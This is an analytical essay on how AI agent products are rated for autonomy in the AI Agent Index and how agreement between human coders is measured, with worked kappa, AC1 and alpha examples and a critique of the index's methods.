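Most importantly, the reviewers didn't code independently. A reviewer who sees "L1-L4" beside a sensible explanation only has to decide whether that rating is acceptable. The same person might have written "L2-L4" if given the product and an empty field. Measuring inter-rater reliability requires two people to code the same products without seeing each other's answers.

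The 1,350 entries also include many on which hardly anyone would disagree, such as each product's name, website, developer and parent company, and whether the developer was a for-profit business. Autonomy is the only field that puts a product on a graded scale, and it accounts for 30 of the entries. Staufer and colleagues don't report which fields the 37 discrepancies were in, and the overall percentage would be the same whether they included all 30 autonomy ratings or none.

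Most of the remaining fields are free text, and those that aren't empty average 14 words. Two coders could describe a product's memory in different words without disagreeing, or leave out different details. Staufer and colleagues give no rule for deciding when such differences count as a discrepancy.

The AI Agent Index also doesn't report a coefficient such as kappa, which discounts the agreement that coders would reach by chance. Such a coefficient couldn't have been calculated from a review, because it requires two complete sets of independent ratings.

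The count is still useful as a record of quality control. Someone other than the original coder looked at every entry, and this led to 37 discussions. But a low count could mean either that the coding was very good or that the reviewers were reluctant to object.

A proper test would take fairly little work, because Staufer and colleagues archived the web pages they cited and released all their annotations. A second team could code the 30 autonomy fields from the same pages without looking at the published levels. The second team couldn't repeat the hands-on use of products that have since changed or closed, but it could repeat the rest.

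### One reader for a whole field

Giving each coder a set of fields, rather than a set of products, makes the products' ratings easier to compare. If seven coders had each rated about four products, and one chose L5 more readily than the others, that coder's products would look more autonomous, and readers couldn't tell that the difference came from the coder. When one person rates all 30 products, a generous coder raises all the ratings, so the order of the products is less likely to change.

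The disadvantage is that a single interpretation can shift every rating. For example, whoever codes autonomy has to decide whether a stop button counts as a way for the user to be involved, and that decision affects every product near the top of the scale. Without a second set of ratings, readers can't tell from the data whether a different coder might have decided otherwise.

Some entries show signs of a shared interpretation. The AI Agent Index uses the same three sentences to explain its ratings of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to both entries, users tend to assign narrow tasks, more complex tasks need a conversation in which the user does the planning, and the agent always returns to the user for further instructions.

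For Codex, the coder then added that it can make a plan and carry it out over several steps, and quoted a line about how it "only interrupts you" when it needs to. Codex got L1-L3, but the quoted line is close to the Index's definition of L4, in which the agent interacts with the user only when it meets a blocker. Claude Code, a similar product, got L1-L4 because of its automatic approval mode. Codex may have left more to its user at the end of 2025, or the wording carried over from ChatGPT may have lowered its rating. The explanations for the two ratings aren't enough to tell, because the one for Codex is about planning and the one for Claude Code is about approval.

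The five products from Chinese companies may be an exception to the arrangement. In their statement of contributions, Staufer and colleagues credit Yawen Duan with leading the annotations for Chinese agents, which makes sense because much of the documentation is in Mandarin. But if Duan annotated every field for those products, any difference between their ratings and those of other products could be partly due to the change of annotator.

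### The autonomy results

Staufer and colleagues report the levels mainly by type of product.

| Type | Number of products | Reported autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products with agentic tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 in design, often L3 to L5 once deployed |

The general pattern is plausible. A chat assistant does one set of actions and then waits for the next message. A browser agent keeps clicking until it has finished the task. A company can build an agent that starts work whenever an email arrives, possibly with nobody watching.

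Two products that the Index files under chat, Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, reach L4, above the L1 to L3 range given for chat products. In the paper, that range describes "chat-first assistants" such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The Index's home page applies it to "chat agents" in general.

Even for ordinary ChatGPT, the autonomy levels are not quite consistent. Staufer and colleagues mention that autonomy can vary within a product, from L1 for regular chat to between L3 and L5 for "deep research". ChatGPT has a deep research mode, which they used to look for candidates, but the ChatGPT entry stops at L2. If the entry covers everything a user can do in ChatGPT, that upper limit seems too low.

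The results also depend on how products are sorted into types. Staufer and colleagues count Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and Browser Use, a tool for automating work on websites, among five browser agents, and say that both leave users unable to take part once the agent has started. The Index's website, however, lists Browser Use as an enterprise product and has five browser agents without it. With groups this small, moving one product noticeably changes any statement about "browser agents".

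AI Agent Store, an online directory, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about two of the products. It gives each product a "subjective rating" out of 100 for how independently it works. ChatGPT Agent gets 87, while ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, gets only 41, although the Index's summary would put Atlas in the more autonomous group. A directory's subjective score is weak evidence that the Index is wrong, but it does suggest that the difference between chat and browser agents isn't obvious to everyone who looks at them.

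The enterprise result needs a different caution, because its two ranges describe different things. Eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help with building an agent, and that help is at L1 or L2. The finished agent runs at L3 to L5. When a platform moves "from L1 to L5", its customer has used a low-autonomy assistant to build a high-autonomy agent, and neither has necessarily been given more freedom. The user may also change from the employee who builds the agent to a colleague who receives its output, or there may no longer be a user.

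The Index's home page also counts "13 agents exhibiting frontier levels of autonomy" without giving a cut-off. The *Further Details* page lists Codex among the four of the 13 that disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. Codex is rated L1-L3, so an agent apparently doesn't have to reach L4 to count as "frontier".

### What a range of levels stands for

Most products in the Index operate across several levels, which the coders recorded as a range. The explanations show that the same notation covers quite different situations.

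| Product | Rating | Why there is more than one level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1-L4 | The user can choose between modes |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2-L4 | The user can take over, give feedback or leave the agent to continue |
| HubSpot Breeze | L1-L3, then L5 | Building an agent and running it are separate stages |
| Comet | L4-L5 | The coder could not tell which level was right |

The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry gives the clearest reasons for its rating. The user can take control of the browser and hand it back, which is typical of L2. The agent can ask for feedback, as at L3. It sometimes carries on if the user doesn't answer, which the coder counted as L4. All three can happen in one task with the same settings, so the user doesn't choose a level in advance.

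Comet's rating is a range because the coder was unsure which level applied. The coder found no real opportunity to take over or give feedback while the agent was working. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, it was "unclear if L4 or L5" because the coder hadn't come across a situation in which Comet asked for approval. Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents stop for approval at payments, so asking Comet to buy something might have settled the question, but that would have come close to the kind of test they had decided not to run.

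The paper describes Comet more confidently than the index entry does. It contrasts Comet with ChatGPT Agent, which has approval gates, and says that Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated". A reader would probably think the coders had confirmed that Comet makes no approval requests, but the entry shows only that they hadn't seen one.

The AI Agent Index also calls Comet's L4-L5 the highest autonomy in the Index, but its *Browser Use* entry rates that product L5, with no range, and it rates deployed Breeze agents L5 too. It is hard to rank a range that means "one of these two" against a single level, and harder to rank it against a range that means "any of these, depending on the mode".

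Averaging the ranges would be a mistake. The midpoint of Claude Code's range is 2.5, but Claude Code may not have a mode at that level. The midpoint of Comet's range is 4.5, but the coder thought the true answer was either 4 or 5. Ranges also make it harder to decide whether two coders agree.

### Which configuration gets the rating

When a product can work at several levels of autonomy, a coder can rate it with its default settings, in a particular mode, or in the most autonomous configuration a user could set up. Under the Index's rule for platforms that customers use to build their own agents, coders assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily configure and also noted the default settings. For other products, they generally gave a range of levels.

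The rule makes a large difference for HubSpot Breeze, which lets companies build agents by filling in templates. By default, an agent's actions require approval. A customer can also set up an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a database record changes, and runs in the background without approval. This second configuration is at L5. An agent left on the default would be at a lower level, depending on which actions the company has to approve.

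The rule is sensible because a platform can produce many different agents, and the most capable one shows the limit of what customers can build. A security team deciding whether to allow the platform would want to know that limit, but a manager who plans to use a template unchanged would learn more from a rating of the default.

It also complicates comparisons between types of product. If coders describe the most capable configuration of an enterprise platform but the whole range of a chat product, the platforms will tend to look more autonomous. The difference in the results is probably real, since agents that start without a user are common on enterprise platforms and rare in chat, but the size of the difference is harder to interpret.

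A product's rating depends just as much on where the Index draws the product's boundary. OpenAI's ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent have separate entries, rated L1-L2 and L2-L4, although users reached both through the same interface. In their case study, Staufer and colleagues describe that interface as ranging from answering questions at L1 to acting on websites at L4. A single entry would have been rated L1-L4, the same as Claude Code. Separate entries for Claude Code's plan mode and its automatic approval would have replaced one wide rating with two narrow ones.

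Under the Index's policy, coders combine a company's ready-made agents and its tool for building agents in one entry if they serve similar purposes, but keep products for different audiences apart. These divisions reflect what companies sell, which doesn't always match differences in autonomy. The earlier edition took a simpler approach. According to the 2024 AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, different releases and configurations of a named system shared one entry, even if they ran on different models. This caused fewer problems because the entries had no autonomy level.

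The index could remove much of the ambiguity by recording two levels for each product, one for the default configuration and one for the most autonomous. Breeze would have a default level below L5 and a maximum of L5. Claude Code's default level would have risen in August 2026, while its maximum might have stayed the same. The coders already noted many default settings, so this wouldn't require much new research. Recording two levels wouldn't help with Comet, because the missing information is about what the product does.

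### L5 and the stop button

In the Index's rubric, L5 means the user is an observer with "no means for user involvement". The coder rated Browser Use L5 because it does all the planning and execution, and the coder saw no way for the user to interact with it except by assigning the task. Yet the same entry records that the "user can pause/stop the agent at any time". The Comet entry contains the same sentence.

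If stopping an agent counts as involvement, neither product can be at L5. The original scale from Feng and colleagues includes an emergency stop at L5, but the Index's short definition leaves this out. The coder seems to have followed the original scale, which is unsurprising because Kevin Feng is on the team, but an outsider with only the rubric could reasonably rate the products differently.

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They name four that run autonomously without a documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, IBM watsonx, n8n and HubSpot Breeze. Breeze, rated L5 when deployed, therefore fits the Index's wording better than Browser Use does. But if it has no off switch, it doesn't meet the original definition by Feng and colleagues, who say that is the one control an L5 agent must have. Breeze may have an undocumented one, and on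 some enterprise platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

Pausing an agent is harder to classify than an emergency stop, which ends the task. A user who can pause an agent, read what it has done, correct it and let it continue has a good deal of influence over the result. Something like this may be possible in Comet, which has a sidebar chat box where the user can write to the agent, although the coder saw no real opportunity to give feedback during a task. The Browser Use entry doesn't explain what a user can do after pausing. Depending on what the user can do, a case could be made for L4 or even L2.

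A clearer rubric would have separate items for stopping an agent, pausing and redirecting it, and taking over its work. Most coders could probably answer each item from a short trial. A rule could then convert the answers into a level, and anyone who disagreed with the rule could apply a different one without coding the products again.

### What has changed since December 2025

In July 2026, the Index's website still described its contents as a snapshot from 31 December 2025. The team accepts corrections and has promised to keep fixing errors, but it does not promise on the methods page to rate new versions of the products.

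Several entries describe products that people can no longer use. The ChatGPT Agent entry, for example, covers a mode that users selected within ChatGPT. OpenAI has marked its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated, and AI Agent Store, which checked OpenAI's documentation in August 2026, lists the mode as no longer available. A cloud browser within ChatGPT has replaced it, which still asks for permission and sometimes needs the user to finish a step.

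OpenAI also discontinued its ChatGPT Atlas browser on 9 August and moved its agentic work into ChatGPT and Codex, according to IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), an analysis updated in August 2026. Atlas was one of the Index's five browser agents. ChatGPT and Codex, which the Index lists under chat, have now taken on work that it treated as typical of browser agents. Their ratings, L1-L2 for ChatGPT and L1-L3 for Codex, predate the move, so both products would need recoding before anyone uses either rating today.

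## How is agreement between coders calculated, and what can the figure hide?

If a second team rated the AI Agent Index's 30 products without looking at the published ratings, the simplest way to measure agreement would be to count the matches. Some matches could be due to chance, since even two coders who never opened the documentation would match sometimes. They would match very often if both gave nearly every product the same answer. Agreement coefficients are meant to correct for chance matches, but they do so in different ways, so the same ratings can show poor agreement on one coefficient and good agreement on another.

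### Kappa, step by step

The simplest case is two coders who answer yes or no about each product, for example to the question "Can the agent finish a task without asking for approval?" Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of products on which the coders gave the same answer. Pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance if each coder gave the same number of yes answers as before but scattered them at random. Kappa is therefore the coders' improvement over chance, as a fraction of the most they could have improved.

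Suppose both coders say yes to 24 of the 30 products and both say no to one. Of the other five, only the first coder says yes to three, and only the second says yes to two. They agree on 25 products, or 83%. The first coder says yes to 90% of the products and the second to 87%, so by chance they would both say yes to 78% and both say no to about 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 79%, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.793) / (1 − 0.793), or 0.19.

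Now suppose they disagree on the same five products, but both say yes to 13 and both say no to 12. They still agree on 83%. Chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.67.

| | Mostly yes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / both no / disagree | 24 / 1 / 5 | 13 / 12 / 5 |
| Raw agreement | 83% | 83% |
| Chance agreement | 79% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
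| Agreement on yes | 91% | 84% |
| Agreement on no | 29% | 83% |

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most products, if one answer is much more common than the others. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. In the extreme case, one coder gives every product the same answer, and kappa is then zero, or undefined if the other coder also gives that answer every time. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 because one coder gave the same answer every time.

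The bottom row of the table helps explain the low kappa. In the mostly-yes case, the coders gave seven "no" answers in total, and only two of those were about the same product. They agree that exceptions are rare but hardly agree on which products they are. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend looking at agreement on yes and on no separately, alongside any overall coefficient.

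### Why an index of agents invites a low kappa

Staufer and colleagues included only products that passed their tests of agency, so nearly all 30 will get a yes on any yes-or-no question similar to those tests, as in the mostly-yes case.

Even careful coders could get a low kappa on such a question. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a reply by Kraemer and colleagues to critics of kappa, who argue that it is hard for any measure to be highly reliable when the subjects are all much alike. The Index's products are alike by design, so coders have few chances to show that they can tell an agent from a less agentic product.

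One remedy is to have the coders rate the rejected candidates too. The Index began with 95 candidates, and although some were rejected for reasons unrelated to agency, the full list should produce a more even mix of yes and no ratings. Another remedy is to ask questions on which the admitted products differ, such as whether an agent reaches L4.

### The argument over AC1

Some researchers prefer to use a different coefficient. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. Gwet assumed that coders guess on only some products, with yes and no equally likely, and he treated lopsided answers as a sign that they rarely guessed. In the mostly-yes example, the chance term falls from 79% to 21%, and the coefficient rises from 0.19 to 0.79.

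Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomized individuals or whole communities, the evaluators agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, which Zec and colleagues found much more plausible.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is how often two coders with the same share of yes answers would *disagree* by chance. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it can be high even when the coders' answers are unrelated. In the mostly-yes example, if both coders kept their shares of yes answers but assigned them at random, they could expect an AC1 of about 0.74, only slightly below the 0.79 they reached by reading the documentation.

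*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) takes the other side after comparing coefficients on a million possible two-by-two tables. AC1 did well and kappa did badly when judged against a coefficient called G, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Prevalence can't affect G, so anyone who thinks prevalence should matter has no reason to accept G as the benchmark.

Vach and Gerke have the better argument in the case of agency ratings, because ratings are meant to tell products apart. One of Zec and colleagues' own results supports them. The evaluators agreed fairly well on the design of each trial (AC1 was 0.78 and kappa 0.23), but Zec and colleagues concede that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one, a problem that the AC1 figure did not reveal.

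Still, no coefficient can replace the table of answers. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient in advance, so that they can't pick whichever looks best, and to report raw agreement and at least one other coefficient alongside it.

### More coders, missing ratings and ordered levels

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to several coders. It counts how many pairs of coders match on each product and calculates chance agreement from all the coders' pooled answers. Raw percentages need more care here because when three coders answer yes or no, at least one of the three pairs must match on every product, so agreement can't fall below 33%.

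Neither Cohen's nor Fleiss' kappa takes account of the order of the levels, so a disagreement between L4 and L5 counts the same as one between L1 and L5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the number of levels between two ratings; with quadratic weights, it is proportional to the square of that number, so a four-level gap carries sixteen times the penalty of a one-level gap.

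Two hypothetical pairs of coders rate 30 products, and every coder puts six products at each level. In each pair, the coders agree on 22 products and disagree on eight. The first pair disagrees only between neighbouring levels, four times between L1 and L2 and four times between L4 and L5. The second pair disagrees four times between L1 and L5 and four times between L2 and L4.

| | Disagreements between neighbours | Disagreements between distant levels |
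|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Ordinary kappa hides a large difference between the pairs. Weighted kappa depends on the weights chosen, which can make the neighbouring pair's result either 0.83 or 0.93. Readers therefore can't interpret a weighted kappa unless the study says which weights it used.

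Weighting doesn't remove the prevalence effect either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave identical scores 79% of the time on one item and never differed by more than a point. Yet weighted kappa was −0.11, because almost all the scores were the same.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As He, Leng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, it works with any number of coders, incomplete ratings and different kinds of scale. The researcher chooses a distance function, which sets how much each kind of disagreement counts. For L1 to L5 this would normally be the ordinal version, which counts a one-level difference less than a three-level difference.

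Alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, which is useful when a coder can't find enough information to rate a product. But this can overstate agreement, because coders are likely to leave the hardest products blank. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, shows how much the choice of cases matters. Physicians rated 667 cases with an alpha of 0.55, but alpha was 0.86 among the 450 cases on which they disagreed least. The researchers made this split openly and for good reason, but a team that quietly dropped the products it found hard to rate would raise its alpha in the same way.

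The intraclass correlation treats levels as numbers and estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the products. If one coder rates every product one level higher than the other coder does, the "consistency" versions give a perfect 1, while the "absolute agreement" versions give a lower figure. Consistency is enough for ranking products, but not for deciding which ones are at L4.

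In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026), two raters scored how easy AI models for satellite data were to access. Most of their disagreement came from different habits at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. One rater systematically gave level 3 to models that had both an installation file and a demonstration notebook, while the other gave some of them level 2.

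Quadratic weights and the intraclass correlation also assume that the levels are evenly spaced. Nobody has shown this for L1 to L5, and the steps between levels have unequal consequences. In the TrustX ARC framework, moving an agent from L3 to L4 usually changes nothing, while moving it from L4 to L5 puts it in the highest risk tier.

### Do L1-L4 and L3-L5 agree?

The Index gives most products a range of levels, and none of the standard coefficients includes a rule for comparing ranges. If one coder rates a product L1-L4 and another rates it L3-L5, they could be counted as agreeing completely, partly or not at all, depending on the rule used.

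| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole range | Disagreement |
| Minimum | L1 with L3 | Two levels apart |
| Maximum | L4 with L5 | One level apart |
| Any overlap | Both ranges include L3 and L4 | Full agreement |
| Jaccard index | Levels in both ranges, out of all levels in either | 2 of 5, or 0.40 |
| MASI | The Jaccard index, reduced because neither range contains the other | 0.13 |
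| Separate levels (Hamming) | Five yes-or-no answers, one for each level | 2 of 5, or 0.40 |

*AcuityBench* uses the overlap rule. Its physicians could choose a label covering two neighbouring levels of urgency when both were clinically reasonable, so it made sense to count that label as agreeing with either. The rule would also suit a range such as L4-L5 if the coder found either level reasonable, but not Claude Code's L1-L4, which means the product works at different levels in different modes. The rule would also reward vagueness, because a coder who wrote L1-L5 for every product would agree with everyone. *AcuityBench* limited this by allowing a label to cover only two neighbouring levels.

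*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) presents MASI, a measure of agreement for labels that are sets. MASI gives more credit when one set contains the other than when the two only overlap. Like the Jaccard index, it ignores the order of the levels, so L1 against L2 scores zero, the same as L1 against L5.

Treating each level as its own yes-or-no question can overstate agreement. A coder who writes L1 and a coder who writes L5 both answer no for L2, L3 and L4. They match on three questions out of five and score 0.60, more than the 0.40 for two ranges that overlap. Menzner and Leidner illustrate the same problem with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which it shows, but if the form also lists twenty other animals, their agreement will be high because they will answer no to all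 twenty.

It is better to decide what the coders are rating before choosing a formula. Comparing minimums is rarely informative, because most chat products can be used as a plain chatbot and so start at L1, which brings back the prevalence effect. Comparing maximums suits the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which set an upper limit. Comparing defaults suits a manager who will install the product without changing its settings, but coders have to record the default separately, because a range such as "L1-L4" doesn't include it.

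Rating each mode separately gives the most information. If one coder rates Claude Code's plan mode L1 and the other rates it L2, but both rate automatic approval L4, it is clear that they disagree only about plan mode. The coders need a shared list of modes before they start, or they will be rating different things. Thirty products with three modes each produce 90 ratings, but the ratings aren't independent, because a coder who misreads the rubric for one mode will probably misread it for the others.

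### Small samples

Thirty products are too few to estimate kappa precisely. The usual large-sample formula, which is itself rough at this size, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.93 for the kappa of 0.67, and −0.28 to 0.67 for the kappa of 0.19. The intervals overlap even though the two results are far apart. With only ten products in the same proportions as the evenly split case, the interval would run from about 0.2 to the maximum of 1.

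Readers need the interval to judge how the rubric would work on the next product, or on the same products a year later. They don't need it if they only want to know how often two coders agreed on the Index's 30 products, since those products are the whole Index rather than a sample.

The 57 trials that Zec and colleagues used were hardly enough to estimate kappa precisely. Kappa was 0.74 for sorting the trials into good and poor quality, with an interval from 0.38 to 1. For the unit of randomization, where almost every answer was the same, the interval ran from −1 to 1, which covers every value kappa can take. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, gives 59 as the number of scans needed to test kappa against a baseline of 0.50, about twice the number of products in the Index.

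Researchers can also estimate the coefficient's uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw products at random from their data, with replacement, recalculate the coefficient, and repeat this several hundred times to see how much it varies. If a product has several modes, researchers should draw them together.

### Coding before discussion

When coders discuss their ratings, the more persuasive one may change the other's mind. If the discussion is meant to settle every difference, agreement afterwards will be close to perfect even if the rubric is poor.

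Researchers usually code the material, calculate agreement and then discuss any disagreements. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports agreement from before its two annotators resolved their differences. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) collected two independent sets of scores, with reasons, for software written by coding agents. A third person then reviewed both sets and chose the final score. This gives users a single rating and keeps the evidence of how much judgement went into it.

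Young and colleagues' raters clarified the boundary between levels 2 and 3 during calibration, before the full coding. An agreement coefficient calculated before such a change measures only how well coders agreed under the old rule. To test whether the new rule works, coders need to rate products they haven't already discussed.

Researchers also have to decide whether the coders should work from the same evidence. If both read the same archived pages, the coefficient measures how consistently they interpret the rubric. Having each coder search independently will usually lower the coefficient, because they may also find different evidence, but the result is closer to the agreement to expect if another team rated the product from scratch.

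### What counts as good agreement

The most common labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. For alpha, researchers usually cite Krippendorff, who advised relying on data at 0.800 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. Researchers tend to drop his caution about the lower range. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), for instance, describes any alpha above 0.667 as "acceptable".

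*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. The labels also hide uncertainty. The kappa of 0.67 above is "substantial", but its interval runs from the border of "fair" to "almost perfect".

The labels also don't carry over to other coefficients. Vach and Gerke argue against applying them to AC1, which usually gives higher values than kappa for the same data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.57) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.76), so a researcher could get a better label just by switching coefficients.

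Passonneau argues that how much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the data. More disagreement is acceptable in a rating that helps a journalist describe a trend than in one used to decide whether a company may install a product.

### From kappa to decisions

For a yes-or-no decision, kappa converts into something more concrete. Suppose a company requires a security review for every agent at L4 or above, and two coders each put a share p of products over that line. By chance they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the products. Kappa is the proportion of that chance disagreement they avoid, so the disagreement to expect is

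2p(1 − p)(1 − κ)

| Kappa | Disagreement if half the products are over the line | If 90% are over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 35% | 12.6% |
| 0.67 | 16.5% | 5.9% |

With 30 products, half of them above the threshold, a kappa of 0.30 means that replacing one coder with the other would change the decision for ten or eleven products. At 0.67, it would change about five. Cihon and colleagues' hardest item, on what actions a system can take, had a coefficient of 0.30, but it had three levels rather than two, so this calculation is only a rough guide to that figure.

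The formula also gives a minimum error rate. If each product has a right answer, exactly one of the two coders is wrong whenever they disagree. At a kappa of 0.30, with half the products above the cutoff, the two coders' average error rate must be at least 17.5%. The true rate is higher if they also make some of the same mistakes, which no agreement coefficient can detect.

A coefficient for the whole scale can be a poor guide to any one decision. The pair of coders above who disagreed only between neighbouring levels had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.93. They never disagreed about whether a product was at L4 or above, so the company's review rule would give the same result with either coder's ratings. But each coder put six products at L5, and only four of those were the same. For the decision about whether a product is at L5, their kappa is 0.58, and they disagreed on four of the eight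 products that at least one of them put there. Under TrustX ARC, the risk tier of the four disputed products could depend on who did the coding.

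## How well do independent human coders agree?

Coders who read source code agreed fairly well about some parts of an agent's autonomy and poorly about others. Cihon and colleagues ran the most direct published test, in which three researchers scored ten applications on five attributes, each with three levels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 overall, but ranged from 0.30 for what actions the system can take to 0.67 for how the agents interact.

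Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer agents. The AI Agent Index doesn't measure agreement between coders, because its team reviewed each other's entries and settled 37 discrepancies but didn't code the entries twice. Much of the evidence on agreement therefore comes from only ten applications.

### Ten applications, read from their code

All ten systems use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems in which agents talk to each other and use tools. Cihon and colleagues picked five by their number of GitHub stars and five that they considered significant. Some have a specific purpose, such as Dream Team, whose agents develop software and check its quality. Others, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which users build their own agents.

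A shared framework makes the coding easier because each setting has the same name in every program. The researchers had a short list of settings and words to look for.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | What to look for in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code | A line that turns code execution off |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine | Settings for the container and the browser |
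| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit | A maximum number of rounds or automatic replies |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user | The human input setting: always, terminate or never |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Code that logs or displays what the agents do |

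Orchestration and human-in-the-loop are mostly about autonomy, while actions and environment are about action scope. None of the four covers goal complexity. Cihon and colleagues left out how specific an agent's goals are because that depends partly on the model and on how people use the application, so their test can't show whether coders would agree about it.

### Behind the coefficients

The five coefficients average 0.54, well below the overall 0.64. Cihon and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the overall figure, but they probably pooled all 50 scores (five attributes for each of ten applications).

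Pooling the attributes can raise kappa even when raters match no more often, because it lowers the agreement expected by chance. Across all 50 consensus scores, half are at the top level, 30% are in the middle and 20% are at the bottom. Raters assigning levels at random in those proportions would match 38% of the time. Scores within a single attribute are more alike, so chance agreement there is higher, averaging 53%.

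In an extreme hypothetical case, two coders never open the code but know that AutoGen applications can usually run code and usually keep logs. They rate every application "higher" on actions and "middle" on observability. Their pooled kappa is 1, but kappa calculated separately for each attribute is undefined, because each coder gave every application the same rating on that attribute.

The table below gives rough estimates of agreement, reconstructed from the published figures. Chance agreement is calculated from the consensus scores, and raw agreement (the share of rater pairs who gave the same score) is the value that would produce the published kappa.

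| Attribute | Applications at lower / middle / higher | Published kappa | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 50% | 73% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

If the raw agreement in the last column is right, pooling the ratings would give a kappa of about 0.66, close to the published 0.64. The average of 0.54 better reflects how well the researchers could distinguish applications on a given attribute.

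Raw agreement on actions was apparently almost as high as on orchestration, but kappa was 0.30 for actions and 0.67 for orchestration. Eight of the ten applications ended up at the top level for actions, so the prevalence effect could account for much of the difference in kappa. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because environment and human-in-the-loop each have seven applications at the top level, and their kappas are about twice as high as the one for actions. If chance agreement on actions had been the same as on those two attributes, its kappa would have been about 0.51, still the second lowest of the five.

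Prevalence can't explain the low figure for observability, where the applications split evenly between two levels. Raw agreement was also the lowest of the five, so the researchers really did have trouble with this attribute. (The paper's text has no application scoring "lower" on observability, whereas its results table puts five there and none at "higher". The text is probably a slip, since Cihon and colleagues go on to explain the result by developers' interest in keeping logs.)

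These estimates assume that the three researchers' individual scores were spread across the levels in the same way as their consensus scores. If their individual scores for actions were less lopsided, prevalence explains less and the researchers disagreed more. The paper reports only the consensus scores, so readers can't check this assumption. Cihon and colleagues also refer readers to an appendix for additional agreement measures, but it contains only the list of settings.

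With so few applications, small differences in kappa mean little, and the gap between the best and worst attributes could come down to one or two applications. When one researcher disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs no longer match. Disagreements of this kind on four applications would produce the 0.47 for observability, and on three would produce roughly the 0.67 for orchestration. For actions, the number of such applications is between three and five, depending on which ones the researchers disagreed about.

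### What the researchers disagreed about

Added tools and frameworks complicated the scoring of actions. Observability was also hard to score, because the researchers had to separate logs that help a developer fix bugs from information that gives a user a real idea of what the agents are doing. They also found it hard to tell whether an environment was really constrained, because an application in a container may still reach other systems through their APIs.

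In each case the setting was probably easy to find, but it was hard to decide whether anything else should affect the score. A coder who relies only on the setting and one who keeps looking can reach different scores, and the more careful coder isn't necessarily right.

The rule for actions also gives an application the highest score unless the coder finds a line that turns code execution off. This makes sense if AutoGen runs code by default, but the line might instead be missing because the application handles its actions through a different framework. Two coders could agree on the top score simply because neither found such a line.

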